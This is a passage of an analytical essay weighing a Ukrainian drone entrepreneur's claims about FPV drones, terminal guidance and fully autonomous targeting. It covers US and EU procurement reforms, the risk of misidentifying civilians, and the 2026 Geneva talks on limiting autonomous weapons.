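They also take longer to arrive. The German magazine Stern reported that Rheinmetall's Skyranger 30, an anti-drone cannon on an armoured vehicle, would reach the German army at least 16 months late, though the company says the delay is five months. Governments share the blame. A Rheinmetall employee told The Atlantic that certifying a new material for a tank's barrel would take at least a year. Ukrainian drone units would change their equipment at least eight times in that year at the pace Fairlamb describes.

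### Would it work in the Pacific?

Azhnyuk expects American officers to tell him that Ukraine's war is very different from the ones the US might have to fight. He agrees, but says the US can still learn from Ukraine's sea drones and from Shaheds, which can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. In the Pacific, drones with that range could reach many islands and aircraft carriers.

This is a good argument for naval and long-range drones, but a weak one for FPVs. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far beyond the range of any FPV that Azhnyuk describes. FPVs could help defend Taiwan's beaches if they were on the island before the fighting started. A Shahed costs the same as 70 FPVs. The US would therefore need to buy a different mix of drones for the Pacific than for Drone Dominance.

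Ukraine's methods should transfer better than its equipment. Fairlamb expects China to jam radio and satellite signals just as Russia does, so American troops would need systems they could modify themselves rather than send back to the factory. She also says the US still needs jets, tanks and ships. She suggests creating a separate "drone wing" with its own prices and purchasing rules instead of trying to reform the whole Pentagon.

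HKS Student Policy Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning Some of the Wrong Lessons* challenges the idea that drones and AI have fundamentally changed war, citing the increasingly effective anti-tank weapons of the twentieth century. That history is a reason to keep tanks, but it doesn't weaken the case for also buying drones.

### What Azhnyuk stands to gain

Almost everything on Azhnyuk's list would bring his company business. On 1 December 2026 he announced that The Fourth Law and Odd Systems were merging under the name The Fourth Law. Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, reports that their products fly on combat drones from about 200 manufacturers. In October the two companies had started Project Foundation, based in Eindhoven, to mass-produce thermal sensors in Europe and the US. It aims to quadruple Europe's output and double America's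 within three years. If the West stopped relying on Chinese thermal cameras, as Azhnyuk says it must, his own factories would have a larger market.

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, took a stake in The Fourth Law in 2026. Venture capital firms and individual investors from the EU, the US and Canada had invested earlier, according to Scroll.media's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk’s The Fourth Law Attracts Investment*. The Fourth Law hasn't disclosed its total funding or named its other investors.

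Some of his claims are supported only by the company's own statements. One is that it makes more thermal cameras than anyone else outside China. Another, in Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions*, is that terminal guidance makes FPV missions two to four times as effective and adds about 10% to the cost of the drone. If so, the cost of each successful mission would fall by between 45% and 73%. A defence ministry could check this by comparing similar units with and without terminal guidance.

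Other parts of his advice have independent support. Roblin's reporting supports what he says about cameras and motors. Azhnyuk also praises Eric Schmidt's companies and Neros, a Californian drone maker whose people he calls "good friends". Neros was the first to complete its order from the first Gauntlet and won the close-quarters part of the second. Perennial Autonomy, which is linked to Schmidt, won the long-range part. Azhnyuk's answer about the Pacific is less self-serving than the rest, because his company doesn't build long-range attack drones, though it sells guidance for them.

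Papperger has at least as much at stake, since Rheinmetall's business depends on governments continuing to buy tanks and artillery.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The US has moved towards several of Azhnyuk's recommendations. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans the Pentagon set out at the end of September for a command that will develop drones and robots across the armed services. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (Reuters, 2026) describes a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones, which is what Azhnyuk means by mass. The command also resembles Fairlamb's drone wing, though it isn't yet clear how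 much control it will have over purchasing.

The command is due to start work in late 2027, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Although a year is a short time to set up a large headquarters, it would be a long delay in buying drones. Each service will have its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). This could help the command reach ordinary units or preserve the old divisions between the services.

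The EU's main project is the European Drone Defence Initiative, a planned network for detecting, tracking and stopping drones. The European Commission's defence roadmap of October 2025 called for an initial capability by the end of 2026 and a complete system by the end of 2027. The initiative addresses only part of Azhnyuk's complaint, because he wants European armies to learn to use large numbers of drones as well as stop them.

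Joint production with Ukraine comes closest to his "defense valley" advice, and his own company is involved. It is developing an interceptor with the Danish firm Terma and working with RSI Europe on making drones in Lithuania. So far it has only a memorandum with Performance Drone Works to explore making cameras and sensors in the US. Such plans can move slowly. Rheinmetall announced several joint ventures in Ukraine, including ammunition, gunpowder and air-defence factories, but by March 2026 only a repair shop for armoured vehicles had opened. Papperger blames Ukrainian bureaucracy.

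## How fast should weapons be made autonomous?

Azhnyuk wants Ukraine and its allies to develop autonomy as fast as they can, partly because he thinks it greatly increases what a drone can do and that an enemy will develop it anyway. There is good evidence that autonomy helps with terminal guidance, but little that it helps with anything beyond that.

### What terminal guidance delivers

On the Latent Space podcast, Azhnyuk cited a soldier with the call sign Grom, whose brigade flies The Fourth Law's drones. He said that terminal guidance alone raised Grom's success rate from 20% to 71%, or about three and a half times. It also extended his kill zone, the strip where a drone will almost certainly destroy anything that enters, from three kilometres to ten. Azhnyuk has given less precise figures elsewhere. He put the gain at two to three times in a LinkedIn post, according to dev.ua's *The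 founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases…*, and his company has also said two to four times.

All of these numbers reached the public through Azhnyuk or his company, and none comes with a definition of success. The definition matters because, as Azhnyuk explained, a drone can damage a target without destroying it or hit it without exploding, and a lone soldier is a different kind of target from a dugout or a radio antenna.

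By Grom's figures, 80 of every 100 flights used to fail and 29 still do. If terminal guidance accounts for the whole improvement, 51 of those 80 failures must have happened in the last few hundred metres, because it can't help earlier in the flight. That is possible where radio shadows are common. But the unit may also have got better drones or more experienced pilots in the meantime, or it may not count drones lost on the way.

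The nearest thing to an outside check is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, based on dozens of interviews. It says the success rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80% when drones steer themselves to the target. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, although the figures allow anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold. Bondar interviewed manufacturers as well as officials, so her numbers may not be independent of the industry's claims.

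Terminal guidance would be worth buying even if the company were greatly exaggerating its benefits. If a drone costs $480 with the module and about $410 without it, the module pays for itself once the success rate rises from 20% to just over 23%.

### The 10,000-fold claim

Azhnyuk claims much larger gains from full autonomy. On the podcast he said it increases an FPV drone's capabilities by four orders of magnitude, and in October 2026 he told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He reaches this figure by multiplying three numbers: a hundred times as many people could use the drones because nobody would need pilot training, missions would succeed ten times as often, and each drone would do ten times as much because it would drop a bomb and return instead of blowing itself up.

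The success rate can't rise tenfold. Grom's 20% can increase at most fivefold, and the 71% he reached with terminal guidance can increase at most 1.4 times. A tenfold rise requires a starting rate of 10% or less, and at 10% every drone would have to succeed. Autonomy should help with jamming, lost signals and pilots who flinch when a shell lands beside them, but it does nothing about broken motors or bombs that don't explode, both of which Azhnyuk lists among the reasons missions fail.

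How many times a bomber drone can be reused depends on its odds of surviving each trip. With a one in five chance of being shot down or crashing each time, it will make five trips on average, and to average ten it must cut that risk to one in ten. Human pilots already fly reusable bombers, so much of the gain from reuse comes from choosing a different drone and doesn't require AI.

The hundredfold increase in users has some support. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, rather than weeks or months. But 100 times as many users would need 100 times as many drones, or 400 million a year at Ukraine's 2025 rate. If the supply of drones is the limit, the extra users add nothing, and full autonomy could offer at most a 50-fold gain (5 × 10), or a 14-fold gain over a drone that already has terminal guidance.

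Even a 14-fold gain would transform an army. But multiplying the gain he claims by his figure of 1,000 for ordinary FPV drones over artillery would make a fully autonomous drone 10 million times as useful as artillery. These figures describe what might be possible if everything went right, and no unit has reported results remotely like them.

Azhnyuk says the parts for full autonomy cost "hundreds of dollars". If they cost $300, instead of the $70 for terminal guidance, a one-way drone would cost $710 per successful mission even if it never failed. Grom's drones, with a 71% success rate, cost about $676. On a drone that flies only once, full autonomy would therefore be worth the higher price only if it saved pilots' time or reached targets that they can't.

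### From demonstrations to the front

In July 2025, Azhnyuk gave The Kyiv Independent a modest forecast of "singular demos" by December. Another Ukrainian company may have come close to fulfilling it a year before he made it.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report on a battlefield test in 2024. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with no video link and instructions to destroy everything they encountered. People later sent other drones to look and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. The quadcopters crashed into their targets, so they weren't fully autonomous in Azhnyuk's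 sense, which requires a round trip.

It is unclear whether Azhnyuk's company staged a full demonstration by December 2025, and wide use had not followed by late 2026. The drone that NPR's reporter saw in October 2026 had only terminal guidance. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that armed drones had struck independently in a few conflicts, but that such use was not widespread.

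On the podcast, Azhnyuk explained the delay by saying that the number of unusual cases in which a behaviour can go wrong grows with its complexity, as the makers of self-driving cars discovered. He said his company had found a wide gap, at every level of autonomy, between a prototype and something ready for production in the millions. This is his most convincing statement about full autonomy, and it is hard to reconcile with the figure of 10,000.

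### What the software can mistake

In her report, Bondar judged that true autonomy was absent from the battlefield in 2024 because the AI wasn't good enough. Sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather, and software tracked fast-moving or camouflaged targets poorly. Target recognition worked at up to two kilometres in the best conditions but averaged one kilometre in combat. Developers also have to fit their models onto small, cheap chips and keep training them on new footage because the enemy changes its disguises.

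When a podcast host asked what would happen if fog rolled in and a drone attacked the wrong thing, Azhnyuk replied that mortar fire can land half a kilometre off. This probably understates how accurate mortar crews are. It also compares a failure of accuracy with the host's concern, which was that a drone could misidentify its target. Better steering would make that problem worse, because a drone that mistook an ambulance for a military target would be more likely to hit it.

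Telling soldiers from civilians is harder than finding tanks. A Fourth Law engineer told NPR that the company's network recognises vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but he didn't mention people. A farmer carrying a spade can look much like a soldier carrying a rifle, especially through a thermal camera. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but they wear the same uniform as those still fighting. Bondar's report opens with a Russian prisoner who saw only drones until he gave himself up. Without a human watching, the drones' software would have had to recognise that he was surrendering.

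The danger also depends on how many of the people in the area are civilians. Suppose software correctly identifies 99% of soldiers and mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers. On a front with 100 soldiers for every civilian, about one attack in 9,900 would be aimed at a civilian. In a town with 100 civilians for every soldier, about half would be. Azhnyuk makes a similar distinction between the Ukrainian front, which he calls a dead zone with virtually no civilians, and counterterrorist operations, which he says involve "a different level of responsibility". A system that passes every test at the front could still be unfit for the wars in which other buyers want to use it.

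### Is a drone like an artillery shell?

Azhnyuk says a human always decides, as a gunner does before firing a shell. For terminal guidance, the comparison if anything understates human control, because the drone's pilot has just seen the target. It fails at level 3, where the software chooses the target. A gunner picks a point on the map, misses cluster around it, and armies have long kept tables of how far shells stray. A soldier who launches a level 3 drone picks only an area. What the drone hits depends on what is there and how the software classifies it, so it could hit a tractor that the software mistakes for a military target.

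A minefield is a closer match. Someone decides where to lay it, and then it harms whoever enters, which is one reason most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut drones similarly: "Everything it sees will be killed." A good level 3 drone would be more selective than a mine and wouldn't lie in the ground for decades, but the person responsible would know just as little about the eventual victim.

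Full autonomy as Azhnyuk describes it would also seem to break Ukraine's current rules. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry bans fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, and a decision at launch doesn't meet that requirement. Kokhanovskyy wants the ministry to change the rule. His next product, a battery of 64 interceptors, would need a human only for the last step.

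Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the human check is an illusion, because operators almost always feel pressure to defer to a faster and more authoritative machine. In Azhnyuk's account of US targeting in Iran, for example, software offers an officer 1,027 targets, a number he seems to have made up, and the officer thinks "Yeah, sounds right" and presses OK. Reviewing that many targets at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. A check like this isn't worth much, but the remedy is to give people fewer targets and more time.

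### Safety and the wolf

Azhnyuk thinks safety matters but objects to letting it slow development. He argues that an army will lose if its enemy makes decisions a thousand times faster, and that dead people can't think about ethics. He compares the situation to meeting a wolf in a forest, where you deal with the wolf first and consult Greenpeace afterwards. He would build what saves lives now and fix the unwanted cases later.

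This is a reasonable rule for a country under invasion, but much weaker advice for Germany or the US, which have time to test. Ukraine may have had some time too. In July 2025 Azhnyuk thought the Russians were about a year behind in autonomy, though he admitted he might not know everything, and a year's lead leaves time for a few weeks of trials. That lead may have shrunk since. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that a weapon of this kind, apparently a Russian one, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

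Azhnyuk also expects the moral argument to reverse within five to ten years. By then, he says, it will be immoral to use weapons without AI because they will be more likely to cause unintended harm, just as it will be immoral to drive your own car on a public road. He may already be right about terminal guidance, since a drone that stays locked on a tank is less likely to hit a nearby house. For software that selects its own targets, the claim depends on error rates that nobody has published. Self-driving car companies can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but armies have no equivalent public data.

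### The case for limits

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and so fails to cover machines that adapt in real time in ways nobody can inspect. Small Wars Journal asks whether the programmer, the commander or the government would be responsible when such a machine kills. The answer seems fairly simple in the Bakhmut test, because someone sent out ten drones with orders to destroy everything. Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander sends a drone after military trucks and it hits a bus, because the commander relied on the manufacturer's tests and the manufacturer may have relied on footage from another season.

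The law could hold commanders responsible for where and when they use a weapon, and the ministry responsible for certifying that it works. But a court could judge a certificate only if the ministry had measured the weapon's errors beforehand.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, raises the other worry, fearing that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Successful designs also spread, and Bondar reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encryption protects the software for longer. Azhnyuk points out that a cheap computer can now run an AI model that was among the best in the world 18 months earlier, and that Russia, China and North Korea can all download such models. He takes this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to expect that any advantage will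 be short and that armed groups with no interest in the law will eventually have the same weapons.

Two of Ukraine's own leaders have warned about autonomous weapons. President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that there was a real chance AI would start making battlefield decisions the next year. He said the world needed peace before then and urged leaders to deliberately slow the development of such weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine. KSL's *Zelenskyy tells UN* reported that he had already called for global rules a year earlier. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that humanity was gradually losing control of AI in combat and called autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium", according to the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal.

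Zelensky and Brovdi offered no new evidence about the technology. But Brovdi's alarm is hard to dismiss as squeamishness, because his forces stand to gain more than almost anyone from autonomous drones. Neither man is proposing that Ukraine stop while Russia carries on. Zelensky appealed to the world's leaders together, and Ukraine's armed forces still aim for as much autonomy as possible while leaving the decision to attack to humans. Azhnyuk and Zelensky probably agree that Ukraine should not restrain itself unilaterally.

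### Geneva and the rivals

Diplomats tried to arrange joint restraint in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks took place under a UN weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists blamed the US as well. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

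The main disagreement is over whether rivals would keep to limits. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes governments' fear that a less conscientious enemy would exploit any restrictions they accepted. The history of landmines gives some reason for this fear. Swissinfo notes that several countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They include Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia. Limits on autonomy would be even harder to police, because inspectors can count mines, but the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software. A treaty is also unlikely to restrain Russia, Ukraine's main enemy, given its conduct in Geneva.

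A treaty could still help with countries that want to buy autonomous weapons but aren't fighting for survival. Governments also don't need Russia's consent to test their own weapons, so whether they can measure error rates before use is just as important.

To be 95% confident that software picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Repeating those trials in every combination of day and night, summer and winter, and open and wooded country would take 24,000 trials. Ten teams each flying 50 unarmed tests a day could finish in 48 days of flying, but they would also have to wait for the seasons to change. Because drones need frequent updates, a ministry would have to certify the target-recognition software separately and let companies change the rest freely. The tests would miss tricks the enemy hadn't yet invented, so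 the ministry would need to keep checking strikes after the weapon was in use.

The right speed also depends on the target. Nobody is aboard a Shahed, and Ukraine has closed its skies to civilian flights, so an interceptor that chooses its own targets there could do relatively little harm by mistake. Governments could allow that almost immediately. They could let drones choose tanks once the software had passed tests like these, but they should leave the choice of human targets to people until someone can show that a machine recognises a man trying to surrender.
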